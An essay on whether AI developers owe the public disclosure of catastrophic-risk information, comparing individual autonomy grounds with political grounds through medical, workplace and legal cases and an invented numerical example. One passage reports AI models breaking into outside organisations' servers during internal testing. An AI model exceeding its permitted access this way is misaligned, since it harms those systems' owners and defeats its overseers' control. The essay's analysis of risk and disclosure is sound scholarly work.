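# Whether political grounds sustain a duty to disclose catastrophic AI risk when individuals cannot act on the information

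## What does it mean for a duty to inform to rest on individual or political grounds?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that an AI system, acting on its own or misused by people, causes mass death, the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control over society. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have information about this risk that almost nobody else has. They test their models for dangerous behaviour, work with unreleased models and estimate how likely disaster is. The people whom a disaster would harm see only part of this information.

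A duty to inform the public about catastrophic AI risk can rest on individual or political grounds. The individual argument is that developers should tell people about threats to their lives so that they can decide how to live, just as a surgeon explains the dangers of an operation so that the patient can decide whether to have it. But a person who hears of a 10% chance of catastrophe can do very little about it. The political argument is that in a self-governing society, citizens can act together to pass laws on AI, so they need to know what they are legislating about, even if none of them can use the knowledge alone.

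### What developers say about the risk

Several leaders and staff of AI companies have publicly estimated the risk from AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has said around 20% (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, known as alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In the same post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

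These numbers are rough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, calls any such estimate a wild guess. Scribner points out that people mean different things by "doom", from literal extinction to a loss of control over society. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build the technology and of the societies that govern it, and rejects the idea that AI has a set probability of disaster, like a roll of dice. If he is right, an honest account of the risk has to include how laws and safeguards could change it.

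Outsiders can read the headline figures in newspapers, but they mostly lack the evidence behind them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' safety practices and testing procedures as so opaque that policymakers and researchers find it difficult or impossible to assess the companies' safety claims. Two disclosures in July 2026 illustrate the kind of fact at issue. OpenAI revealed that its AI system had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Both cases involved a model that the company was still using only internally (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026), so no customer could have discovered how it behaved by trying the product.

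Amodei has come close to accepting a duty of candour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and says that Anthropic has always informed the public about AI risks, although the risk report he links to is redacted. In his second essay, he argues that publishing detailed analyses of risk improves society's oversight. This reason is political because it concerns what people can do with the analysis as a public rather than as individual readers. However, he offers it as part of a strategy for raising standards across the industry, and a company that publishes for strategic reasons may stop when its strategy changes. A duty or a law would bind the company even then, and Amodei also wants legislation that requires risk assessments.

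Other insiders also complain that candour has been scarce. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported on a warning letter that current and former employees of the two companies published in June 2024. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press and express fear in private. Amodei himself said, "For too long the industry lied", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Money is an obvious motive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in its account of Amodei's views, warned that the sums at stake will tempt leaders to play down risk and hide alarming test results. These remarks are testimony from people in a position to know that public statements have differed from private beliefs, though they do not measure how much the companies withhold.

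### Hazard information and the duty to disclose it

Hazard information is what a developer knows or believes about the chance, causes and scale of serious harm from its systems. It includes a chief executive's guess that the chance of such harm is 20%, even though no experiment produced that number, and the log of a test in which a model acted outside its assigned task.

The definition excludes claims that the risk is worth taking. In October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). This argument combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. A developer may well have special knowledge relevant to the estimate, but it has no comparable expertise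 in judging how much danger is acceptable. Amodei said in an interview reported by Quartz that he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make the decisions about AI.

A disclosure duty is a moral duty to tell others about a hazard before anyone asks. It demands more than a duty not to lie. A company that answers every question truthfully but volunteers nothing has not lied, yet it has breached any disclosure duty it had. The duty also differs from a duty to obtain consent, since a developer could tell people about a risk without asking their permission to take it. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, raises the issue of consent when he asks whether the leaders of AI companies have asked eight billion people for permission to take the gamble. His next question is about disclosure: "Do eight billion people know that that's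 what they believe?"

### Why the ground of the duty matters

The ground of a duty is the reason the duty exists. If a duty has only one ground, it lapses when that reason no longer applies.

Someone who notices that the ice on a lake is thin ought to warn a skater, for the skater's safety. Most of the details of the duty follow from that reason. The warning should reach the skater before they step onto the ice, and it only needs to include the fact that the ice will not hold. The duty ends once the skater has gone home for the winter.

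Company directors' duty to give shareholders annual accounts rests instead on the shareholders' authority to replace them. The accounts therefore go to every shareholder in time for the annual meeting, and they cover the directors' conduct as well as the dangers to anyone's savings. Even a shareholder who does not intend to sell has a claim to them.

On the individual ground, a developer must inform a person because the information helps that person control his or her own life, which resembles the case of the skater. The political ground is that citizens must be told because they have a right to govern shared dangers together, which is closer to the case of the accounts. Häggström (2025) relies on an idea of this kind in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, where he argues that developers should not go ahead without the population's collective democratic consent. In his view,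 that would take elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and an electorate that understands the subject.

The same duty can have both individual and political grounds. If one ground fails, the other still supports the duty, though the people with a claim may change, as may what the developer has to disclose and when. Anyone arguing that developers should be open about catastrophic risk therefore also needs to identify the grounds for that duty. Someone who defends openness on the individual ground, and then concedes that individuals can do nothing with the information, may give up the duty because they overlook the separate claim that citizens have as a body.

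A duty to inform can also end by waiver, when the holder of the claim releases the person who owes the duty. A patient does this when she tells her doctor that she would rather not hear the odds. Only the holder can waive the duty, and who the holder is again depends on the ground. Waiver and lapse both end the duty, whereas a duty outweighed by some other consideration still exists. For example, a developer might have good reason to withhold a test result that would help someone build a weapon, but it would still have to disclose the result as soon as the danger had passed.

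### Actionable information and its decision value

Information is actionable for someone if it could change what that person has most reason to do. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to measure this. The decision value of a piece of news is the expected value, given the news, of the best choice after hearing it, minus the expected value, given the same news, of the choice that looked best before. In symbols, with s for the news, U for how good the outcome is for the recipient, and E[ · | s] for an average over possible outcomes that uses the probabilities appropriate after hearing s:

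V(s) = E[U(new choice) | s] − E[U(old choice) | s]

Both terms use the probabilities that hold after the news, so the formula compares only the choices. Bad news makes every option look worse. Comparing how well a person expects to do before and after hearing it would therefore show a loss and wrongly suggest that ignorance had protected them. The formula's result is never negative, because the old choice remains available and the new one is by definition at least as good. It is zero if the old choice is still the best.

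The formula applies to an example from Häggström. A taxi driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Suppose, using invented figures, that a passenger values the five minutes at $5 and counts a fatal crash as a loss of $10 million. A passenger who believes the jump is safe will agree to it. Given the true risk, agreeing has an expected value of 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $10 million, or about −$100,000, while refusing has a value of zero. Learning of the 1% risk therefore has a decision value of about $100,000. Now suppose that the driver has locked the doors and does not ask. The danger is the same, but the decision value is zero because the information cannot change what the passenger does.

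Decision value thus depends on the recipient's options as much as on the size of the threat. An individual's options are limited to what they can do alone, while a legislature can pass a law. So the same news can have no decision value for any individual citizen but a great deal for citizens collectively.

V measures what the best response to the news would achieve, so people who panic or ignore the news may gain less, or even lose. It also does not settle whether anyone has a claim to be told, since people often want the truth about their situation even when they can do nothing about it. Decision theorists tend to average V over all the news that might arrive, which suits someone who is deciding whether to pay for a test and does not know the result. A developer that has already run its tests knows the result, so the relevant quantity here is the value of that particular news.

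### An invented case

A single example with simple numbers lets us compare the two grounds. In a hypothetical country, one developer is building a very capable AI system. All figures in the table are invented.

| Feature of the case | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Population | 200 million |
| Risk of catastrophe, as the public estimates it | 0.1% |
| Risk of catastrophe, as the developer privately estimates it | 2% |
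| Value to each person of escaping the catastrophe | $1 million |
| Private precaution | Costs $5,000 and cuts the buyer's own risk by a hundredth |
| Law | Costs $2,000 a head and halves the risk for everyone |

Both reductions are proportional, so if the developer's estimate is correct, the precaution lowers the buyer's risk from 2% to 1.98%, and the law lowers everybody's from 2% to 1%. The case assumes that the catastrophe would strike all the inhabitants alike, that none could escape it by moving abroad, and that they would believe the developer if it told them its estimate. The $1 million figure is used to make costs and risks comparable and is not a claim about what a life is worth.

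The case is starker than reality in one respect, because this developer does not disclose its estimate, whereas Amodei and Musk have stated theirs. It is milder in another, because 2% is far below the figures either of them has given. Häggström reports that 2% is also the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's personal threshold, below which he would not consider the risk of human extinction a good enough reason to halt AI development.

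Any inhabitant can buy the private precaution without asking anyone else. But the law takes effect only if the legislature passes it, and both the legislators and the people who elect them believe that the risk is 0.1%.

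## How much of a person's claim to be told remains when that person cannot avoid the danger?

The idea that people should hear about a danger before deciding whether to face it is most developed in medicine. Ancient doctors followed the opposite rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes a Hippocratic text that advises them to reveal "nothing of the patient's future or present condition". Modern medicine requires informed consent, which means that a doctor may not treat a competent adult until the patient has understood the proposed treatment and freely agreed to it. Since the 1970s, the leading defence of this rule has appealed to autonomy, a person's control over their own life.

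### The argument from autonomy

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer in four steps:

1. A competent adult has the authority to decide which serious risks to bear.
2. Nobody can make that decision about a risk without knowing of it.
3. Someone who imposes a serious risk on other people must not take the decision away from them.
4. So whoever imposes a serious risk must tell the people who would bear it.

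Disclosure works in a hospital because the patient can refuse treatment. Her refusal binds the surgeon even if every expert disagrees with her, so learning of the danger gives her something to decide. Step 4 also depends on the assumption that a person who knows about the risk can accept or decline it, but no single inhabitant can decline a catastrophe that would strike the whole country.

Employees are in an intermediate position because they can refuse a hazard but often lose a lot by doing so. *The Right To Know In The Workplace* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1982) describes a general consensus that workers have a right to know about health hazards, with a corresponding moral obligation to disclose relevant information. By then American regulators had guaranteed workers access to their medical and exposure records. NIOSH, the US workplace health institute, treats the right to know as part of autonomy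 and links information about toxic exposures to safe decision-making. A worker who learns that a solvent damages the liver can wear a mask, ask for a transfer or resign.

*The Case of the Burnside Foundry* (Gibson, 1984) bears on workers who cannot afford to resign. It starts from a newspaper account of a disaster at a steel foundry in South Chicago. Six men refused to work on a furnace floor where water had collected, because molten steel explodes when it meets water. The company sent them home, and they came back the next day. The day after that, a jammed ladle spilled its steel into the water, and four men died of their burns. Workers had recognised the danger, but their knowledge did not prevent the explosion.

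Gibson concludes that informed consent to a workplace hazard requires an effective right to refuse, which workers lack in practice if they may lose their jobs for using it. She argues that workers should still be told about hazards they cannot refuse, because the right to know is an indispensable part of consent, both before they take a job and for as long as they keep it. An employer who denies workers the power to refuse has therefore wronged them and still owes them the information. Her remedy is to give workers that power. Saskatchewan, Canada, let individual workers refuse dangerous tasks on normal pay, and its authorities considered each of 1,500 refusals legitimate. In Sweden, safety committees on which ordinary employees elected most of the members could shut down an unsafe operation.

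Her argument also means that whoever creates a risk cannot escape the duty to inform by taking away the choices of the people in danger. Otherwise, the taxi driver in the earlier example could escape it by locking the doors. A developer is in a similar position. Outsiders have no choice partly because it decided to go ahead without asking them, so it can hardly cite their helplessness as a reason to keep quiet. Still, the passengers' main complaint is that they are locked in. Hearing the odds would not get them out of the car, and the autonomy argument gives a clear reason for telling them only if the information would help them regain some control.

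### Neighbours of a dangerous factory

The residents of Manfredonia in southern Italy lived about a kilometre from a chemical plant. In 1976 an explosion at the plant released several tonnes of a solution containing arsenic trioxide, and 150 people went to hospital with acute arsenic poisoning. From 1988, Italian law required the mayor and the prefect, the central government's local representative, to inform inhabitants about the plant's hazards and what to do in an accident. The prefect drew up an emergency plan, but the residents had still not been told this information when the plant stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

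Forty of the residents brought a case, and in *Case of Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998) the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Italy had failed to secure respect for their private and family life. Its reason, which closely resembles the autonomy argument, was that they had waited years for information that would have let them assess the risks to their families of continuing to live in the town. The Court found a breach without asking for proof that any of them would have left. It also awarded each of them ten million lire for non-financial harm, although none had shown a financial loss. So even a resident who would have stayed had lost the chance to weigh the risk and choose.

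Families in Manfredonia had that chance because they could move away if they found the risk too high, or stay and learn the emergency procedure. An inhabitant of the invented country cannot move out of range of the catastrophe, so the Court's reason does not apply to her unless the information could affect some other choice she has.

### From one patient to a whole population

Several writers have tried to extend informed consent from patients to everyone an engineering project puts at risk. Critics in business and engineering ethics reply that the concept does not suit large groups.

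A surgeon knows exactly whose consent she needs, while the planners of a factory or a dam cannot identify the people it will affect as precisely. With catastrophic AI risk, the people affected are easier to identify in one way, since they include everyone alive, but they also include people not yet born, whom nobody can ask.

Informed consent also gives each person a veto, which is reasonable when the operation is on the patient's own body. If each of the invented country's 200 million inhabitants had a veto over the AI project, one objector could stop it, however safe it was. The same rule would let one AI enthusiast block a safety law, because the law also affects everyone.

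The most serious objection is that consent comes after the main choices have been made. A patient accepts or refuses a treatment the doctor has already chosen, but people who share a technological risk have an interest in taking part earlier, while slower development, a different design or no project at all are still possible. Asking them only for a yes or no at the end leaves those choices to the developer.

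Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, adds that patients seldom dispute the aim of medicine, whereas people often dispute the aim of a technology. She quotes opponents of 3G phone masts who thought the existing network was more than sufficient and the new masts served only luxury. If people dispute the purpose, they need more than a list of side effects to make an informed judgement. She concludes that decisions about technological risk need a more extensive procedure than medical consent, one that gives the individual less decisive authority.

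These objections weaken the case for requiring consent much more than the case for disclosure. A developer can publish its estimate without knowing exactly whom it endangers, and nobody gains a veto by reading it. Publication can also come early enough for people to propose alternatives. But separating disclosure from consent removes one reason for it. A surgeon has to inform a patient because her uninformed agreement would not authorise the operation. A developer that does not need an individual's agreement does not have this reason to inform them, so the individual ground for disclosure has to rest on what else the person could do with the information.

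### One resident's calculation

A resident of the invented country values escaping the catastrophe at $1 million and can cut her own risk by a hundredth for $5,000. While she believes the public estimate of 0.1%, the precaution is worth 0.001 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 to her, so she does not buy it. If the developer tells her that it puts the risk at 2%, the precaution is worth 0.02 × 0.01 × $1 million = $200, still far below its price. Her best choice is to keep her money with or without the news, so the news has zero decision value.

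| Risk she believes in | Expected saving from the precaution | Saving minus the $5,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (public estimate) | $10 | −$4,990 |
| 2% (developer's estimate) | $200 | −$4,800 |
| 25% (top of Amodei's range) | $2,500 | −$2,500 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $0 |

The precaution reduces her risk so little that the risk would have to exceed 50% before it was worth buying. Suppose that for the same $5,000 she could buy a shelter that halved her risk. At a risk of 0.1%, the shelter would save her $500 in expectation, so she would not buy it. At 2% it would save her $10,000, so the news would lead her to buy it and would be worth $5,000 to her after the shelter's price. The individual ground is weak in the invented case because the only available precaution hardly works, and it would be stronger if a better one existed.

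### What one person can still do

Besides leading a person to buy protection, a forecast of catastrophe could affect how she saves, what work she does, whether she has children, and whether she gives money or joins a protest.

Suppose a saver can spend $20,000 now or invest it and have $30,000 in twenty years, after inflation. She values a dollar equally at either date, and the money is worthless to her if the catastrophe comes first. At a 2% risk over that period, investing has an expected value of 0.98 × $30,000 = $29,400, so she should still invest. She should spend the money now only if the risk is above one third.

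A saver whose $20,000 would grow only to $20,200 would respond differently. Waiting is worth about $20,180 to him if the risk is 0.1%, but $19,796 if it is 2%, as the developer estimates. He should change his mind when he hears that estimate, but he gains only $204 by doing so. Modest news changes the decisions of people who were already nearly indifferent, and they gain little because their two options were almost equally good. But if the risk were 25%, spending the money at once would leave him about $4,850 better off.

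A student deciding whether to spend ten years training as a doctor faces much the same problem as the saver, with years of her life at stake. This kind of calculation is less useful to a couple deciding whether to have a child. Some couples would not let a 2% chance of catastrophe affect their decision, while others would care about it a great deal. The developer cannot tell which couples would care, so it cannot judge that its estimate is irrelevant to all of them.

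People who work for the developer or are thinking of joining it have the best individual claim. They can refuse, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, and Gibson's argument applies to them almost unchanged. They would still be in danger after resigning, but they can decide whether to help create that danger.

Donations and protests act on the danger itself, through other people. Suppose a $1,000 gift to a safety group would cut everyone's risk by one billionth of its size. The catastrophe would cost the invented country 200 million × $1 million = $200 trillion. At the developer's estimate of 2%, the expected loss is $4 trillion, and the gift would avert $4,000 of it. At the public's estimate of 0.1%, the gift would avert only $200. A resident who cares as much about strangers as about herself should therefore give once she knows the developer's estimate, and by her standards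 the news has a decision value of $4,000 − $1,000 = $3,000. If she counts only the benefit to herself, the gift is worth a five-hundredth of a cent.

So the result of zero assumes that the resident both lacks options and is self-interested. Someone whose plans include protecting other people can use the information, and the individual ground supports her claim to the extent that those plans are part of how she runs her life. Her gift barely reduces her own danger, though. Like a protest or a vote, it has value because it benefits millions of others.

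### Medical findings that lead to no treatment

Geneticists have argued for decades about whether to tell people things they cannot act on, such as a test result showing a raised risk of a disease that no doctor can prevent. In this debate, "actionable" generally means that medicine can do something about the finding, which is a narrower meaning than before. But one clinical geneticist in *How Clinicians Conceptualize "Actionability" in Genomic Screening* (2023) would limit the word further, to findings with a known treatment or surveillance programme that saves lives, while other clinicians define it very broadly.

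Most of the Belgian genetics centres in *Criteria for reporting incidental findings in clinical exome sequencing* (2019) tell patients about unexpected findings only if treatment or preventive screening exists. Several staff members thought disclosing other findings would harm patients, who might not understand them or be able to cope. Some also admitted to feeling powerless. Others found it ethically difficult to withhold something as important as a future brain disease, and one centre said it would report serious findings even if untreatable.

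The case for telling people rests on personal utility, the value a result has for someone apart from any treatment. *Personal genome testing* (2011) treats a desire for certainty, preparation for the future and decisions about having children as weightier forms of personal utility than frivolous ones such as learning one's earwax type. *Guideline for feedback of individual genetic research findings* (2022), written for genomics research in Africa, accepts both medical actionability and personal utility as good reasons to return a result.

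Bunnik, Janssens and Schermer (2014) argue in *Personal utility in genomic testing* that a result has personal utility only if the test is clinically valid, meaning that it does predict the disease, and the person could reasonably use the information. Estimates of AI risk do not easily meet this validity condition, since Hinton calls any such number a wild guess. A developer that publishes only its best guess invites this objection. If it also published the test results behind the guess, readers could judge how much weight to give it. People can still learn from a poor forecast what the company believes, which matters to anyone deciding whether to work there.

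The best evidence on what happens when people receive such news comes from research on Alzheimer's disease. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. When the Risk Evaluation and Education for Alzheimer's Disease (REVEAL) study began in 2000, healthy people who learned they carried the variant could do nothing medically about it, and the expert consensus was against testing healthy people, largely because experts feared the emotional effects.

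Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009) tested this fear in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*. They recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with the disease. A genetic counsellor told them that the test had no medical benefit, and everyone gave blood. The researchers then randomly assigned 111 people to learn their result and 51 not to. Both groups saw charts of the risk for people of their age and sex with an affected relative, and those who learned their result saw an extra line for their own genotype. Over the following year, everyone answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression and distress about the test.

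| Average over the year | Told their result | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 63) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression (0 to 60) | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test (0 to 75) | 6.9 | 7.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the team had set five points as the smallest change that would matter clinically. The average obscures a difference among the people who learned their result, since carriers of the variant scored 8.5 for distress about the test and non-carriers scored 4.8. But carriers were no less likely than non-carriers to say they would take the test again.

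Some of the 51 people who did not learn a result resented not knowing. Eight of the 51 (16%) withdrew from the study, compared with six of the 111 who learned their result (5%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that withholding a result also has drawbacks.

Some participants also acted on what they learned. Zick, Mathews and colleagues (2005), in *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, followed 148 of them for a year and found no significant differences in health, life or disability insurance. But carriers changed their insurance for long-term care, which people with dementia often need, more often than other participants did. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* (Bemelmans, Tromp and colleagues, 2016) gives the figures as 16.7% of carriers (eight people), 1.9% of non-carriers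 (one person) and 4.4% of people who had not learned their result (two people). With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The test could still help carriers make decisions even though medicine had nothing to offer, because they could prepare for the cost of the disease.

Other changes were probably less useful. Bemelmans and colleagues report that 52% of carriers changed some behaviour to try to prevent Alzheimer's, compared with 24% of non-carriers and 30% of those who had not learned their result. Much of this consisted of taking vitamins or medication, though the review notes that no evidence-based method of prevention existed. People who act on bad news do not necessarily benefit, because what they do may not work.

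Only part of this applies to AI. Long-term-care insurance helps someone who falls ill while the rest of society keeps working. An insurer could not pay claims after civilisation collapsed, and nobody would be left to collect them after extinction. Buying insurance, the most useful response that the Alzheimer's studies found, would therefore not help. People can still plan for the future, and they still want to know where they stand.

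APOE testing also shows that a result can become more useful over time. Wood, Langbaum and colleagues (2026), in *CONNECT4 APOE*, note that experts now recommend the test before patients with early Alzheimer's receive the newer drugs against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, because carriers run a higher risk of side effects. Someone who learned her genotype in 2003 may therefore find a medical use for it two decades later. Similarly, a resident who can do nothing with a developer's risk estimate this year may find it useful later, when she chooses a career or a better precaution comes on the market.

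### Distress and the wish to know

If news has no decision value for someone and upsets her, telling her appears to make her worse off. The formula for decision value leaves out any pain the news itself causes, so even mild distress could outweigh the case for disclosure.

The same kind of news can affect people very differently. *Anticipate and Communicate* (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2013) describes two women whose brain scans revealed something nobody had been looking for. One, a medical student, had treatment that she credits with saving her life. The other learned she had a small tumour that might never affect her health, chose not to treat it for the time being, and spent almost ten years watching it anxiously. Most people who heard the developer's estimate would be closer to the second woman's position.

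The randomised trial offers some reassurance, but its participants were unusual. They had all chosen to take the test, had counselling first and had a family history of the disease, and the researchers screened out people with severe depression. Other studies in the review by Bemelmans and colleagues found more distress. In one, eight of 27 carriers said they felt depressed a month after learning their result, and four still did after ten months. None of the non-carriers did, but the study had no comparison group of people who weren't told their result. Another study compared carriers who knew their status with matched carriers who did not. Those who knew did much worse on a test of recalling a story, averaging 22.9 out of 50 for immediate recall compared with 31.9. They did no worse on a test of recalling a drawing, and the study was not randomised, so the knowledge may not have caused the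 difference.

Bad news about AI would reach people without a counsellor, including people who never asked for it. It would also offer less relief. About half of the people who learned their APOE result in the trial heard that they did not carry the variant, whereas a higher estimate of a shared catastrophe is bad news for everyone. But accurate information can calm people who had feared worse. The 598 older adults in the study by Wood and colleagues put their chance of developing Alzheimer's at 47% on average. Within a week of hearing their result, their estimates had fallen by 13 to 16 percentage points, even though nearly three quarters were carriers. Some members of the public must also have exaggerated ideas about AI.

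Many people also want to know and are prepared to pay to find out. Kopits, Chen and colleagues, in *Willingness to Pay for Genetic Testing for Alzheimer's Disease*, surveyed 276 close relatives of patients, and 60% said they would ask their doctor for the test even if they had to pay for it themselves. In the German focus groups reported in *Tension between the need for certainty and numerous uncertainties* (2025), participants' reasons for wanting to know about untreatable conditions in newborns included life planning and certainty. Some people would rather not know, and they have an interest in not being told.

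The evidence weighs against withholding information to protect people's feelings. The measured distress was mostly modest, and many people want the truth for reasons unrelated to treatment. But the evidence does not establish a strong individual duty to volunteer information. A hospital can respect personal utility by offering a result to patients who want it, and a developer could do the same by publishing its estimate where interested people can find it. A resident planning her life mainly needs to know how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come, along with enough evidence to judge whether the estimate is credible. She has little personal use for a detailed account of how the company's safeguards failed in a test.

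### Misleading people and leaving them uninformed

Suppose that the developer publicly puts the risk at 0.1% while its managers believe it is 2%. The resident would not have bought the precaution at either figure, so the lie does not change her decision. She still has a complaint, because the developer deliberately gave her a false picture of her own situation in order to manage what she thinks and does. A dying patient whose doctor invents a hopeful prognosis has the same complaint, even when no treatment exists. The duty not to mislead people therefore does not depend on whether they can act on the information.

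A duty to volunteer information is harder to justify than a duty not to lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a rival to the autonomy argument, the view that consent rules exist to prevent abuses such as deceit and coercion. This view easily explains why a doctor must not lie, but not why a doctor who has given a clear and honest account must try again on noticing that the patient has misunderstood, since nobody has deceived the patient. Most people think the doctor should correct the mistake. The reason must have something to do with what the patient needs in order to decide, so it loses force when the patient has nothing to decide.

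The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in the Manfredonia case. The residents had also relied on the right to freedom of expression, which includes a freedom to receive information. The court held, by eighteen votes to two, that this right did not apply. It stops a government from blocking information that others are willing to share, but in circumstances like these it does not oblige the government to collect and spread information on its own initiative. The residents won instead on the right to private and family life, where it mattered that they could have used the information to decide where to live.

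Judge Jambrek proposed a middle position, that a government must hand over what it knows once potential victims ask for it. This would help a resident of Manfredonia, who could see the factory from her town. It would help less when people do not know what to ask about. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could have requested the records of a break-in by an unreleased model before learning of the break-in. Judge Palm, with five colleagues, left open the possibility that in other circumstances a state might have to spread information that "by its nature could not otherwise come to the knowledge of the public". Much hazard information about AI fits this description. However, the judges were interpreting the duties of states and did not rule on what a private company owes.

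The duty not to mislead can require a developer to speak. If a company called its systems safe and later found that they are not, staying silent leaves people with a false belief that the company created. The same applies if it publishes the tests its model passed and gives the impression that there were no others. If Coxon is right that executives understate their private fears in public, they may already be breaching this duty, even if they have said nothing false.

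In the invented country, much depends on why the public believes the risk is 0.1%. If people got the figure from the developer's press releases, the developer has to correct it, even though no resident would buy the precaution after hearing the truth. If they arrived at it on their own, the company deceives nobody by staying silent. Any duty it has to inform individual residents must then rest on their other plans and their wish to know. For most residents those reasons are real but modest. They are weakest for the details of how the danger arises and what might reduce it, because one person can seldom use such details.

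## Why might citizens as a body be owed information that no one of them can use alone?

A resident of the invented country gains nothing for herself from the developer's estimate, because the only precaution she can buy hardly works. But the country as a whole can pass the proposed law, which would cost $2,000 a head and halve everyone's risk. If the risk is 0.1%, as the public believes, the law saves each person 0.001 × 0.5 × $1 million = $500 in expectation, which is less than it costs. At the developer's estimate of 2%, it saves each person $10,000. A legislature that weighed these figures would reject the law before hearing the estimate and pass it afterwards. In expectation, each resident would then be better off by $8,000 and the country by $1.6 trillion.

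The estimate is worth a great deal to the residents together, but that alone does not give them a claim to it. A drug company's secret formulas would also be valuable to the public, yet few people think the company must therefore publish them. Political philosophy offers three further reasons for a claim, and they lead to different duties.

### Three versions of the political ground

On the instrumental version, citizens should have hazard information because informed citizens make better laws. This version rests on instrumentalism, the view that the right to rule should go wherever it best secures some moral benefit, such as welfare or a just distribution. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, cites the philosopher Richard Arneson as a defender of this view. Arneson is writing about who should rule, but the same reasoning applied to disclosure would oblige the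 developer to tell the public what it knows when that leads to better results, and not otherwise.

The duty therefore depends on the numbers. The law is worth passing only if the risk exceeds 0.4%. If the developer privately put the risk at 0.3%, the legislature would be right to reject the law with or without that figure, so the instrumental version would give no reason to reveal it. It could even count against disclosure. Suppose alarmed legislators responded to the 2% estimate with a worse law, which cost $15,000 a head and only halved the risk. Each resident would then lose $5,000 in expectation because of the disclosure.

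On the authorisation version, anyone who exercises power over people needs their permission, given through democratic procedures, and that permission does not count if they do not know what they are permitting. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2024) defends this view, which requires that citizens know enough to grant, refuse or withdraw their permission. A risk of 0.3% is three times what the residents think they are living with, so they have a claim to be told about it even though the law would still not be worthwhile.

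The equal-standing version holds that someone who has power over others and withholds information from them makes them his inferiors, much as a small child is under a parent's authority, even if every decision he makes is good for them. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, whom Brinkmann quotes, holds that just institutions must "be able to display the fact of their justice to ordinary persons". On this view, ordinary people must be able to see for themselves that the developer is acting fairly, even if a committee of experts already knows it.

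All three versions support disclosure in the invented case as it stands, but they diverge once the details change.

| Does the developer owe the public its estimate? | Instrumental | Authorisation | Equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is 2%, and publishing it would lead to the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The estimate is 0.3%, too low to justify the law | No | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator learns of the 2% estimate and imposes the law without telling the public why | No | Yes, unless citizens gave the regulator this power and can check its use | Yes |

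*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) separates two reasons for open government that arguments for it often mix. The first is that openness checks abuse, which entitles people to demand information when they suspect officials of misconduct. The second is that officials are the citizens' agents, so citizens may ask how their business is being conducted without suspecting anything. Suspicion is a poor basis for requiring disclosure about AI, since a developer can behave honestly throughout and still run a 2% risk of catastrophe.

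### Lazar's argument

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, writes about opaque computer systems rather than catastrophic risk. One of his examples is COMPAS, a secret program used in American decisions about whether to hold defendants before trial. He argues that the power such systems create gives rise to a duty to explain how people use that power.

He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. The head of the company that owns COMPAS can affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. The defendants scored by COMPAS have no similar control over the company.

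The next premise is that power of this kind conflicts with three values. It threatens people's liberty by exposing them to the risk of wrongful interference, and their equality by placing some above others. It also conflicts with collective self-government if a few people shape the lives of everyone else. Lazar thinks good results can outweigh these objections only if no less objectionable means would achieve as much, and that even then something regrettable remains. Arneson would reject this premise because, as an instrumentalist, he thinks good results are enough to justify power. Still, Lazar's condition is awkward for a secretive developer, which would have to show that it could not have achieved the same benefits openly.

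The objections are removed, and not just outweighed, only if power serves justified ends, follows proper procedures and belongs to people with a right to it. Lazar assumes, without arguing for it at length, that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. His reason is that rulers who depend on their subjects' permission are partly under their subjects' control, which restores some of the lost equality.

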